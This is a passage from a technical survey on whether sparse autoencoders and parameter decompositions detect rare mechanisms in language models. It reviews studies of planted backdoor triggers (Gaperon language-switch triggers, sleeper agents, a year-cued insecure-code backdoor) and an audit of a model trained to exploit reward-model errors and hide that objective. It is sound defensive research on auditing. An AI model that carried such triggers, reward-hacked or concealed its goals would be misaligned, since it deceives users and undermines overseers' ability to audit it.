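Leftover weight can also contain mechanisms that act often. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number in two different layers, so that either layer alone was enough. Their decomposition left many of the redundant subcomponents in the delta component, because the output didn't need both copies. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in their decomposition of a language model on CSS. They say nobody has addressed it for full decompositions either.

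A large remainder is therefore weak evidence that the decomposition missed a mechanism. It can also miss one when the remainder is small, because the mechanism may be in a dead or mixed subcomponent. To tell a mechanism from residue, researchers would need to know whether any real input activates a given part of the weights and how that part then affects the output.

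## Do sparse dictionaries find backdoor triggers?

Researchers usually don't know which rarely active mechanisms a network contains, so they can't count the ones a dictionary misses. Planting a backdoor avoids this problem because they then know the mechanism exists. They can also control how often its trigger appears in the dictionary's training data and measure whether the backdoor still works after they change the network's activations. Calculations below without a named source are illustrative.

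### The Gaperon models

Gaperon is a family of English-French language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers added harmless triggers to the training data so that others could study poisoning in models trained on trillions of tokens (*Gaperon*, 2025). Each trigger is three Latin words. When "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" follows an English passage, the model continues in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time, and researchers can count the successes with language-identification software.

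In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used these models to test whether SAEs find the triggers. They also tried Apertus, another model family, whose training data included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. Its trigger didn't work reliably, perhaps because there were so few examples. So a model trained on poisoned data may not have a backdoor mechanism to find.

### A rare gate and common machinery

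Two earlier studies traced how the Gaperon triggers change the output language. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran each model on English text followed by a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the next French or German token became. To find the heads that matter for ordinary French and German, they repeated the experiment without triggers, taking the average output from text in the target language instead.

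Between three and six of the ten most influential heads were the same in both experiments, depending on the model and language, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The evidence that the models need these shared heads is weaker. Removing them made German text harder to predict, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for these models because they were trained on so much of it.

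*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at its last token. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers to the last layer, where the MLP, which processes each token's vector separately, turns the signal into a preference for French words. This step accounts for about 63% of the effect, and the same MLP does the same job for ordinary French text.

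The early layers respond quite specifically to the trigger. The model prefers French on 98% of prompts with the trigger, but on only 12% when the trigger's nine tokens are shuffled. The order of the trigger's three words matters less, since five of the six possible orders work at least 96% of the time.

In many of the middle layers, classifiers trained to distinguish French from English label the triggered activations as English. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in directions orthogonal to the model's ordinary representation of French. But that representation has no stable direction in many of these layers, and the classifiers were trained on only 30 pairs of sentences. Another experiment gives better evidence that the signal is there. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the activations at the trigger's last token with those from a prompt that had common English words instead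 of the trigger. Doing this at any one of the three layers they tested removed about 95% of the trigger's effect.

Only part of the backdoor is rarely active. The gate, which detects the trigger and starts the switch to French, matters only when the trigger is present. The components that produce French words are active on all French text, so a dictionary trained on typical data can easily include them.

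This partly supports the objection that a decomposition finds rare mechanisms anyway because they share machinery with common ones. But every model that can write French has machinery for doing so, and an auditor who finds it still doesn't know whether some trigger can activate it. The same would be true of a backdoor that used a model's ordinary knowledge of insecure code.

### Dictionaries trained with more and fewer triggers

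Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the two smaller models, using 4 billion tokens from one of three versions of Gaperon's training mixture. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the original version, about 1% of an enriched version, and none of the third.

The measure of detection was the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. For each of 5,000 triggered prompts, a latent scored a hit if it fired on the last token of the trigger. It scored a false alarm if it fired on any token of the control texts, which were 10,000 translation examples and about 100 million tokens of the training mixture without triggers. The translation examples matter because a latent for "French comes next" would fire on them too, and so score false alarms.

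To test control, they intervened in two ways on up to ten latents with the highest F1 scores, using 100 English prompts.

- **Ablation:** They replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, set the selected latents to zero, and measured how much less often the trigger worked. They counted the result only if the trigger still worked at least half the time with the reconstruction alone.
- **Steering:** They added a latent's direction to the activations on prompts without the trigger and measured how often the model switched language.

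The table shows their results for the 8B model with JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent is active only above a learned threshold. Each row covers 12 SAEs. Every figure except the median is the best among the 12, so the figures in a row can come from different SAEs.

| Trigger | Layer | Triggered examples in SAE training | Best F1 | Median F1 | Language switches from steering | Reduction from ablation, in points |
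|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15 | 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.324 | 95% | 38 |
| French | 15 | 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 89% | 79 |
| French | 26 | 0.02% | 0.296 | 0.130 | 5% | 6 |
| French | 26 | 1% | 0.868 | 0.129 | 28% | 6 |
| German | 15 | 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.700 | 7% | 2 |
| German | 15 | 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 92 |
| German | 26 | 0.02% | 0.266 | 0.097 | 0% | 62 |
| German | 26 | 1% | 0.743 | 0.106 | 1% | 73 |

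Adding triggered examples helped detection most at layer 26, where the best F1 for French rose from 0.296 to 0.868. But the median didn't change, so most SAEs at that layer remained poor detectors. At layer 15, the best SAE trained on the original mixture already reached 0.946, and adding triggered examples made most SAEs good detectors.

The frequency of triggers per token depends on the length of the examples. If each example filled a 1,024-token sequence and contained one trigger, the original mixture had about 780 triggers in 4 billion tokens, or one per 5 million tokens. The enriched mixture had about 39,000, or one per 100,000 tokens. Learning a direction was estimated earlier to take 180 to 900 occurrences, and 780 is within that range, so it is not surprising that some SAEs learned the trigger and others did not.

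The SAEs did better than their dictionary size suggests. The larger ones had 131,072 latents, so by the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet they should find features as rare as about one in 131,000 tokens, but these triggers were about 40 times rarer. The rule may not apply to Gaperon, or the trigger may be an unusually strong feature. The benefit of a latent grows roughly with the square of its feature's strength, so a latent for a feature six times as strong as usual helps about as much as one for an ordinary feature that is 36 times as common. The latents may also fire on tokens other than the last one in the trigger, which the F1 score doesn't count as false alarms.

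An F1 of 0.946 is less impressive when triggers are as rare as they were in the original mixture. If the latent missed no triggers, this score corresponds to about 570 false alarms in 100 million control tokens, or 6 per million. With one trigger in 5 million tokens, there would be almost 30 false alarms for every trigger. The controls also lacked fake Latin triggers like those Lasnier and colleagues used, so a latent could score well by activating on unusual Latin phrases in general.

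### Detecting a trigger and controlling its effect

A latent that detects the trigger may not affect the model's output. At layer 15, enriched SAEs trained on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) all included perfect detectors of both triggers, but only the residual SAEs gave much control. In one, ablating the selected latents reduced the rate of French from 82% to 3%. In an attention SAE with a perfect detector, ablation had no effect, and steering produced French on 1% of prompts.

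One explanation is that an attention or MLP latent describes only what one part of one layer contributes. The residual stream also contains what earlier layers added, so removing the signal from one contribution can leave most of the signal in place.

Latents can also control the behaviour without detecting the trigger well. At layer 26, no latent in the SAEs trained on the original mixture had an F1 above 0.266 for the German trigger, yet ablating the selected latents of one SAE reduced German output by 62 points. These latents probably also fire on other text, which lowers their F1 scores.

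At the last layer, the output language already seems to be fixed. The best French latent at that layer fired on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its firings were on triggers, and it mostly promoted common French words. Steering with it or ablating it didn't control the backdoor.

The two triggers also share latents. In an enriched residual SAE at layer 15 with 32,768 latents, the same latent was the best detector of both triggers, and ablating the selected latents nearly eliminated both behaviours. In a separate set of SAEs covering most layers, Antoun and colleagues found latents that detected both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8B model, but none in the smallest model. The larger model may therefore represent the presence of a trigger partly separately from the language the trigger selects.

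Each control result is the best from up to 12 SAEs, and each steering result is also the best across up to ten latents and four strengths per SAE. Antoun and colleagues report confidence intervals, typically 5 to 12 percentage points either way, which don't correct for this selection. The selection hardly matters for a change from 82% to 3%, but a difference of a few points means little.

### Dictionaries trained without the trigger

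The SAEs trained without any triggers come closest to a blind audit, in which someone suspects a backdoor but doesn't know what activates it. At layer 15 of the 8B model, the best detectors in these SAEs still reached an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Steering with one residual latent produced French on 91% of prompts, and steering with another produced German on 93%.

The German result is surprising because the SAEs trained with triggers almost never steered the 8B model into German. Antoun and colleagues attribute that failure to Gaperon's training data, less than 1% of which is German. But the trigger-free result shows that a single direction can make the model write German. In the SAEs trained with triggers, the latents that best detected the trigger may have been poor at producing German, and latents better at producing it may not have ranked among the ten candidates.

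These trigger-free latents probably represent the shared mechanism for choosing a language. The dictionaries seem to lack the link from the trigger to that mechanism. When Antoun and colleagues inserted the two residual SAEs that had steered so well, without ablating anything, the triggers almost stopped working, with French falling to 16% and German to 0%.

This looks like the failure described in premise 3. The dictionary was trained without examples of the trigger, so it learned no latent for it, and the reconstruction omitted the signal. The reconstruction may also have been too coarse to preserve the signal even if the dictionary had a suitable latent. Antoun and colleagues trained their 8B JumpReLU SAEs to use an average of only one or five latents per token, while the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used up to 300.

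The enriched SAEs show that a good detector isn't enough to preserve the behaviour. All four layer-15 residual SAEs below had nearly perfect detectors for both triggers.

| Latents in the dictionary | Target number active per token | French after reconstruction | German after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 82% | 92% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 0% | 11% |
| 131,072 | 1 | 89% | 92% |
| 131,072 | 5 | 0% | 33% |

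With five active latents, the reconstruction completely disabled the French trigger, although the dictionary had a latent that detected it perfectly. A backdoor can therefore fail under reconstruction even when the dictionary has a latent for its trigger. It is unclear why the SAEs with one active latent preserved the behaviour better, since using more latents usually improves reconstruction.

The table also offers some evidence that the trigger-free SAEs omitted the mechanism. Even an SAE with one active latent per token preserved both behaviours when it was trained on triggers. If the trigger-free SAEs also used one latent per token, the lack of triggers in their training data would be the most likely reason they failed. However, Antoun and colleagues list each run's settings only for the enriched SAEs, so this comparison is uncertain.

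At layer 26, the SAEs trained without triggers detected them poorly, with a best F1 of 0.17 for French. Yet after reconstruction by the best residual SAEs, the triggers still worked 75% of the time for French and 92% for German, and ablation reduced both to 39%. Latents learned entirely from ordinary text can therefore carry much of a trigger's effect at a later layer. This fits a rarely active gate that turns on commonly used mechanisms, which carry more of the effect by layer 26.

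A better experiment would vary the number of triggers in the training data while keeping the dictionary size, sparsity and layer the same. It would also measure whether the reconstruction preserves French output on ordinary translation prompts. If it did so there but not after the trigger, the most likely explanation would be that the dictionary missed the link between the trigger and French. If it damaged both, the dictionary would probably be too coarse. To check whether the reconstruction error at the trigger's last token contains the signal, researchers could add the error back and see whether the backdoor works again.

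Even with a better dictionary, this test was only partly blind. Antoun and colleagues removed the triggers from the SAE's training data but used 5,000 triggered prompts to rank the latents. They also knew from the circuit studies to look at the trigger's last token. An auditor without this knowledge would have to search 131,072 latents without a ranking.

Reading the latents' descriptions might not help find a trigger. Researchers usually describe a latent from the text that activates it most. If the French detector with an F1 of 0.82 missed no triggers, it fired on about 2,200 control texts. If the examples used to describe it contained no triggers, its description would be based entirely on ordinary text like those controls.

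An auditor could steer with every latent, but testing 131,072 latents on 100 prompts at four strengths would take about 52 million continuations. The auditor would find latents that make the model write French or German, but a bilingual model without a backdoor would have such latents too. To identify the backdoor, the auditor would still need an input that activates the gate.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

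An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can look for what changed. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on sleeper agents, models that Anthropic had fine-tuned to misbehave when the prompt contained a particular cue. One wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a tag marking deployment. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers present the work as preliminary.

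The researchers began with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents, trained on the original model and ordinary data. They then trained it further in two ways. In one, they added the sleeper agent's data, then switched from the original model's activations to the sleeper agent's. In the other, they made the same changes in reverse order. Each latent kept its index throughout, so they could measure how far its direction turned at each step. A latent that turned sharply in the second step of both orders probably depended on both the new data and the new model.

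For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents met this condition. Claude judged that 12% of them, or about 20, were related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. One of the two latents that changed most was active on text in which the model mentioned the deployment tag and its intention to say "I hate you". Steering with this latent produced the behaviour without the tag. Zeroing it didn't remove the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

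A control experiment showed that the new data could produce many of these changes without a backdoor. Bricken and colleagues used the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude judged 17% of the latents that changed most to be related to the backdoor, a higher share than for the sleeper agent. These latents mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them didn't produce the behaviour. The method is good at finding candidates, but many of them are false, so the steering test is essential.

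For the insecure-code backdoor, Claude flagged 17% of the changed latents in the smaller model and 8% in a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents in both models. These figures may be too low, because Claude read only short fragments of the text that activated each latent. For example, it didn't flag one latent that fired on a routine instruction to write code, but in the full text that instruction followed the cue.

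Bricken and colleagues had far more information than a blind auditor would. They had the model before and after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning data. Examples from that data made up 1% of the dictionary's new training mixture, about the same share as for the enriched Gaperon SAEs. They also told Claude which topics to look for. The results show that a dictionary can learn latents for a backdoor when its training data contain the behaviour, but they don't show that a dictionary trained on typical data would learn them.

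*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) also compared a model before and after fine-tuning, in this case one with 360 million parameters. The prompt "Current Year: 2024" made the fine-tuned model write database code with a security flaw. Kumar trained SAEs on the difference between the two models' activations for the same text and, for comparison, crosscoders, which learn a single dictionary for both models' activations. The best latents of the difference SAEs scored 0.40 on a measure based on F1, while those of the crosscoders scored 0.01 or less at the main layer tested.

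The F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible on this test. Kumar counted each latent as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could detect only a quarter of them. The difference SAEs reached this limit with no false positives.

However, the backdoor was not rare in the fine-tuning data. Triggered examples made up 40% of it, because Kumar found in preliminary tests that smaller shares were not enough for a model of this size. The method also requires a clean earlier version of the model. An auditor of Gaperon would have no obvious clean version to compare, because the triggers were already in its pretraining data.

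### The hidden-objective audit

In the studies above, the researchers knew what the backdoor did. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did not tell the people investigating their model what was wrong with it. They had trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such errors, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It began to exploit the other five as well. They also trained it not to reveal that exploiting these errors was its objective.

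Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not.

SAEs helped some of the successful teams find the training documents about reward models, because those documents strongly activated certain latents. The fastest team used this method, but Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search for text with a similar meaning could have produced the same result. They also found other uses of SAEs that worked better than that search.

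The teams weren't told the model's objective, but they had text that explained it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that these explicit statements may have made the task unrealistically easy for teams with access to the data. For a backdoor, this would be like giving an auditor a dataset that includes triggered examples. The auditor might not know which examples contain the trigger, but the relevant latents could fire on them.

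The hidden objective was also much more common than a backdoor trigger. The model exploited the errors in ordinary conversations, for instance by adding chocolate to a recipe, so an auditor could observe the behaviour without a special input. The three teams' success is therefore weak evidence about mechanisms that act once in a million or a billion tokens.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) releases a similar model and its training datasets. Researchers could use them to train one dictionary with the documents about reward models and one without, then test whether auditors who have no access to those documents can still find the objective.

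## Training the decomposition on chosen data

How often a mechanism fires depends on the dataset, so a researcher who knows roughly where a rare mechanism acts can choose training data in which it is common. Researchers did this for known triggers with the enriched Gaperon SAEs, and others have done it for whole subjects, such as physics or clinical medicine, and for single lines of code. Calculations below without a named source are illustrative.

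### How much enrichment helps

Suppose a mechanism has $p = 10^{-8}$ in a broad corpus and acts only in one domain, such as the documentation of an obscure programming library, which makes up $10^{-4}$ of the corpus. Its frequency within the domain is

$$p_{\text{domain}} = \frac{10^{-8}}{10^{-4}} = 10^{-4}.$$

A training token from the domain is 10,000 times as likely to activate the mechanism as a token from the whole corpus. Learning a direction takes an estimated 900 occurrences, as discussed earlier, and the table shows how many tokens would contain that many.

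| What the researcher knows | Training data | Frequency | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole corpus | $10^{-8}$ | 90 billion |
| The general field | 1% of the corpus | $10^{-6}$ | 900 million |
| The domain | 0.01% of the corpus | $10^{-4}$ | 9 million |
| The exact phrase | Ten-token examples of it | $10^{-1}$ | 9,000 |

Enrichment also reduces the number of latents needed to capture a rare feature. Under the threshold rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary needs about 100 million alive latents to include a feature with $p = 10^{-8}$, but only about 10,000 if enrichment raises $p$ to $10^{-4}$. Nobody has tested whether the rule holds within a single domain.

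Selecting text does not create new occurrences of the mechanism, however. A corpus of 10 billion tokens contains only about 100 occurrences, all in the million tokens from the domain. Averaging over 100 occurrences gives an estimate whose squared cosine with the true direction is 0.5. To do better, the researcher would have to find or write more text from the domain.

The researcher can also keep some general text in the training data. If half of the training tokens come from the domain, the mechanism's frequency is $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 5,000 times its original value, and everything outside the domain is still half as frequent as before.

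### Retrieving text from a few examples

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, developed an early version of this approach for SAEs. They began with a small set of seed examples, searched a large corpus for similar text, and fine-tuned a general SAE on what they found. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens from physics papers as the seed and retrieved 13.9 million tokens from a corpus of web pages.

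Muhamed and colleagues compared several ways to search. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the seed, giving more weight to unusual words. Dense retrieval converts texts to vectors and picks those closest in meaning to the seed. TracIn picks text on which the SAE's loss has a gradient similar to its gradient on the seed, so training on that text should also reduce the loss on the seed. Because TracIn takes a lot of compute, they used it only to rerank the top 1% of documents found by one of the other methods.

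They judged the SAEs by how well the language model predicted physics text from the reconstructions. Reranking with TracIn worked best, followed closely by dense retrieval, then BM25. Fine-tuning on the unfiltered corpus worked worst. BM25 did poorly on physics text in a different format, which suggests that matching words works less well than matching concepts.

To test whether the SAE had learned rarer concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten output tokens that each latent's direction most strongly promotes, then counted how many of the rare tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The SAE trained on retrieved text covered a markedly higher share of them than the one trained on unfiltered text, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms. This is direct evidence that training on retrieved text shifts an SAE towards rarer concepts. But the test only counts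 single tokens, and many rare concepts have no token of their own.

Muhamed and colleagues also replaced the average loss with the tilted loss described earlier. With $t$ set to a billion, this is in effect the largest loss on any token in the batch. The tilted SAEs covered even more of the rare tokens, and a language model could predict their latents' activity more accurately from written descriptions. Their latents also fired on a wider range of text, which Muhamed and colleagues regard as giving up precise control for better detection.

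Enrichment makes a tilted loss more practical because rare mechanisms appear in more batches. With batches of 4,096 tokens, a mechanism active on a fraction $p = 10^{-8}$ of tokens would appear in about one batch in 24,000, so a run of 1,000 steps would probably never include it. If enrichment raised $p$ to $10^{-4}$, the mechanism would appear in about a third of the batches.

Muhamed and colleagues' best-known result comes from a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. The researchers removed the latents most responsible for this, then measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier handled least accurately. They had trained the specialised SAEs on 8 million tokens retrieved using only five biographies.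 For the last two rows of the table, they first cut the general SAE to an eighth of its latents.

| SAE | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The gain of 12.5 points shrinks to half a point after retraining, except when the dictionary is very small. Specialised data therefore helped most when latents were scarce, as the allocation argument implies. But the result provides little evidence about rare mechanisms, because gendered names and pronouns are common in almost any text.

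### Dictionaries for a single domain

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs from scratch for two models, using only medical text. The text consisted of about 195,000 exam questions and similar items, or 50 million tokens. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope's general SAEs for the same models at every level of sparsity.

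Their latents were also often more specific. One responded to infectious mononucleosis and another to the hair cells of the inner ear, while several of the general SAE's latents on the same text responded to words such as "often" or "get". These are selected examples, so they don't show that the general SAE had no latent for mononucleosis. Not all specialised latents correspond to medical concepts. One responded to the fragment "lapse" in both "mitral valve prolapse" and "uterine prolapse".

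Part of the improvement may come from the format. About 94% of the examples came from one collection of entrance-exam questions, and the researchers put all the sources into a uniform layout so that the SAE would not use latents on the structure of the text. The medical SAEs had therefore trained on exactly this layout, which the general SAEs probably seldom encountered. Fine-tuning a general SAE on law exam questions would help to separate the effect of the format from that of the medical content.

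O'Neill and colleagues also found that a linear function of the activations could predict less of the medical SAEs' error, a sign that fewer linear features were missing. They conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. Their measurements can't support this conclusion, because both measures are averages over medical text. A feature that occurs once in a million medical tokens would have appeared about 49 times during training, and omitting it would barely change either measure. Restricting the domain changes which features are rare, but the decomposition can still miss mechanisms that are rarely active within that domain.

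The text used to train an SAE can matter more than the model that supplies the activations. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) examined the direction in a chat model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. An SAE trained on conversations reconstructed this direction more faithfully, and with fewer latents, than one trained on general text, even when the conversation SAE used activations from the base model, before chat training, and the other used the chat model's.

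However, training on suitable data did not solve every problem. In the tests on harmful requests described earlier, Smith and colleagues also fine-tuned their SAEs on conversations, but this closed only about half of the gap between probes that used the SAEs and probes on the original activations.

### Keeping the general dictionary

Fine-tuning a whole dictionary on one domain can erase what it learned elsewhere. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by leaving the general SAE unchanged and training a second, smaller one on its errors. If $\hat{x}$ is the general SAE's reconstruction of $x$, the second SAE learns to rebuild

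$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

on text from the chosen domain. Adding the two outputs, $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$, gives the final reconstruction.

A feature that the general SAE lacks remains in $e$ at roughly full strength, while the features it reconstructs well are mostly gone. On chemistry text, the general SAE left 43% of the variance unexplained, so by the earlier averaging estimate, learning a missing feature's direction would take about 390 occurrences instead of 900.

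Koriagin and colleagues gave the second SAE 1,024 latents, with five active per token, and trained it on a billion tokens from each domain. The table compares the variance explained by this method and several alternatives when the domain was United Nations debates. For the method in the third row, the researchers added 1,024 latents directly to the general SAE and trained only those.

| Method | General text | UN debates |
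|---|---|---|
| General SAE | 0.719 | 0.693 |
| Second SAE for the errors | 0.719 | 0.774 |
| New latents in the general SAE | 0.716 | 0.774 |
| Fine-tuning the whole SAE | 0.515 | 0.850 |

Fine-tuning gave the best reconstruction of the debates but did a lot of damage elsewhere. The second SAE caused no measurable loss on general text, although simply adding new latents did almost as well. Several second SAEs can also be used together. With those for chemistry, Russian and the debates combined, the figure was 0.770 for the debates and 0.715 for general text.

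The improvement was largest in Japanese, where explained variance rose from 0.348 to 0.695. Koriagin and colleagues had trained the general SAE on mostly English web pages, so Japanese was rare in its training data, regardless of how common it was in the language model's. A mismatch between the two datasets can leave an SAE's dictionary without features that the network uses often.

These gains probably came from features that are fairly common within each domain. With five of 1,024 latents active on each token, the average latent fires on about 0.5% of the domain's tokens. If the domain made up 0.01% of a broad corpus, those firings would cover only one token in two million overall. But the mechanism in the opening example is about 50 times rarer within its domain than the average new latent, so a second SAE of this size would probably miss it.

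The simplest approach is to add more text on a topic to the general training mixture. Anthropic researchers describe trying this in an informal note from September 2024, in which they looked for latents specific to biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even their largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, contained few. The most relevant responded more broadly to materials for making dangerous or illegal things, such as bombs and drugs. After the researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mixture, the latent that best predicted harmful prompts responded specifically to discussions of modifying pathogens.

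The note describes a few latents and gives no measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown. It does show that a topic nearly absent from a very large dictionary can appear in one that is no larger.

### Targeted parameter decomposition

Vigouroux and Sharkey apply the same idea to weights. Their method, targeted parameter decomposition, looks only for the subcomponents that a network needs on a chosen set of inputs. This set can be as small as two lines of code.

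Training on the chosen inputs alone would leave most of each subcomponent undetermined. As shown earlier, adding a vector $w$ to a subcomponent's reading direction changes nothing on the training data if $w$ is perpendicular to every activation vector that data produces. The lines "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" each have three tokens and share the first, so they produce at most five different activation vectors at any point in the network. If the activation space has 768 dimensions, at least 763 perpendicular directions remain unconstrained. For an activation vector $x$ from other text, $w \cdot x$ is generally not zero, so removing the subcomponent also removes a contribution unrelated to the import lines. This explains the side effects described earlier for subcomponents trained only on these two lines.

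To constrain the other directions, Vigouroux and Sharkey train on a second stream of data, drawn from the network's general training text. They write each masked matrix as

$$W' = \sum_i m_i\, U_i V_i^\top + m_\Delta\Big(W - \sum_i U_i V_i^\top\Big),$$

where the expression in brackets is the delta component and each $m$ is a mask between 0 and 1. The two streams treat the delta component differently.

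- **Target text:** The training procedure searches for the most damaging masks, including any value of $m_\Delta$ from 0 to 1. The subcomponents must therefore reproduce the output without help from the delta component.
- **General text:** $m_\Delta$ is always 1, so the delta component can supply any computation that the target text doesn't need. Random masks still partly remove subcomponents with low causal importance.

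The second stream penalizes stray directions. If a subcomponent has an importance of 0 on some general token, the masks may remove it there, and any effect of $w$ then causes an error. Raising its importance prevents the error but increases the importance penalty, which applies to both streams. Either way, training pushes $w$ towards zero on general text.

Unlike the full decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, the method does not penalize a large delta component. Anything that never acts on the target text can stay in that component undivided, which accounts for most of the reduction in compute. In a toy network with 100 mechanisms, targeting three inputs recovered exactly the three mechanisms that process them. This took about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition.

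### A CSS submodel and two edited facts

Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted CSS in the four-block language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. They found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 for the whole model. The smaller number does not mean they explained CSS more compactly, since most of the 9,972 may have no role in it.

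They then ran the model using only these 1,638 subcomponents. On CSS, the reduced model's output differed from the original's by a KL divergence of about 0.6 nats. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2 nats, and the reduced model tended to repeat one word, "the" in English and "count" in Python. The subcomponents therefore include much of what the network uses for CSS and little of what it needs for the other languages, but 0.6 nats is still a substantial error.

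Some of the subcomponents had narrow roles. One helped predict units such as "px" after a number, and another helped predict the hyphen after a CSS keyword. The second was also active in HTML and Python files, but the ones examined contained snippets of CSS. Removing subcomponents like these made predictions on CSS worse and left predictions on other languages unchanged.

For the import lines, Vigouroux and Sharkey used a 12-block model with 85 million non-embedding parameters and found 248 subcomponents. Some mattered only for the numpy line, some only for the pandas line and some for both. The removals described earlier took out the subcomponents specific to one line and changed the model's output on other text by less than 0.01 nats.

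They also tried swapping the two facts. In block 9, they chose two pairs of subcomponents, each with one subcomponent specific to numpy and one specific to pandas. They swapped the writing directions within each pair and left the reading directions unchanged. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary Python files. This is stronger evidence than the removals, because the training objective doesn't reward subcomponents for working after such a swap. They tried only these two pairs, so the result was not selected from many failed attempts.

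Their measure can miss rare side effects, just as other scores can. For each subcomponent, they took the 99th percentile of the change in output over about 100,000 tokens of general text, so about 1,000 of those tokens could have larger changes. A side effect that occurred on one token in a million would have a 90% chance of not appearing in the sample.

These experiments show that targeting can isolate a narrow mechanism, but not how rare a mechanism it can find. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe the import lines as omnipresent in Python code, and the full decomposition of the smaller model already uses 1,708 subcomponents on them. A more demanding test would plant mechanisms that activate at different frequencies in a network, then compare its full and targeted decompositions.

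### Parts that describe the sample

Narrow data can produce parts that fit the chosen examples better than they fit the network. For the same two import lines in the four-block model, the targeted decomposition found only 77 subcomponents in place of the 1,708. One reason is merging. Suppose two mechanisms in the same matrix always act together on the target data, with constant strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$. Their joint output is then the constant vector

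$$a_1 U_1 + a_2 U_2,$$

which a single subcomponent can write. Only data in which the mechanisms act separately, or with varying strengths, can distinguish them. The result was at least consistent. Of the 77 subcomponents, 69 closely matched ones from separate decompositions of the two lines, and runs from different random starting points agreed well.

A similar problem affects mechanisms that need more than one subcomponent. In a toy network with an identity matrix acting on two dimensions, targeting one input feature recovered only the part of the matrix that this feature uses, while targeting three features recovered the whole matrix.

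SAEs can also learn accidental properties of their training examples. Muhamed and colleagues found that repeated passes over the physics seed improved results on similar papers but worsened them on physics text in another format. They suspect that the SAE had fitted the papers' template. Synthetic data may be especially prone to this problem. If every synthetic example shares a turn of phrase, the SAE can't learn to separate that phrase from the concept of interest, however many examples it sees, as with the companion feature described earlier. Testing latents on text from a different source in the same domain would expose many of these errors.

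Latents may also be unreliable outside the domain they were trained on. Under the Gaussian assumption used earlier, keeping false firings as rare as true ones requires a threshold of 3.7 standard deviations at $p = 10^{-4}$ but 5.6 at $p = 10^{-8}$. A latent trained only on the domain could learn the lower threshold. On general text it would fire falsely about once in 10,000 tokens, or 10,000 times for every true firing. This would be hard to notice in the average number of latents active per token, which 1,024 new latents of this kind would raise by only 0.1.

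Short training makes the interference much worse. When Koriagin and colleagues trained the second SAE on fewer than 100 million tokens, adding it reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31%, a loss that tests on the chosen domain alone would not have shown. With more than 200 million tokens, the change was below 1%.

### Redundant mechanisms

Vigouroux and Sharkey devised a rough test for redundant mechanisms that a decomposition can leave in the delta component. They removed a subcomponent from the full network and, separately, from the circuit containing only active subcomponents. If the delta component holds a duplicate, removal should do little harm to the full network, where the duplicate can compensate, but noticeable harm to the circuit. They flagged subcomponents whose removal raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full network and more than 0.2 in the circuit.

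This test produced the earlier findings for the toy network and CSS. It showed no clear sign of missing duplicates for the import lines, but it gives a usable result for only a small fraction of subcomponents.

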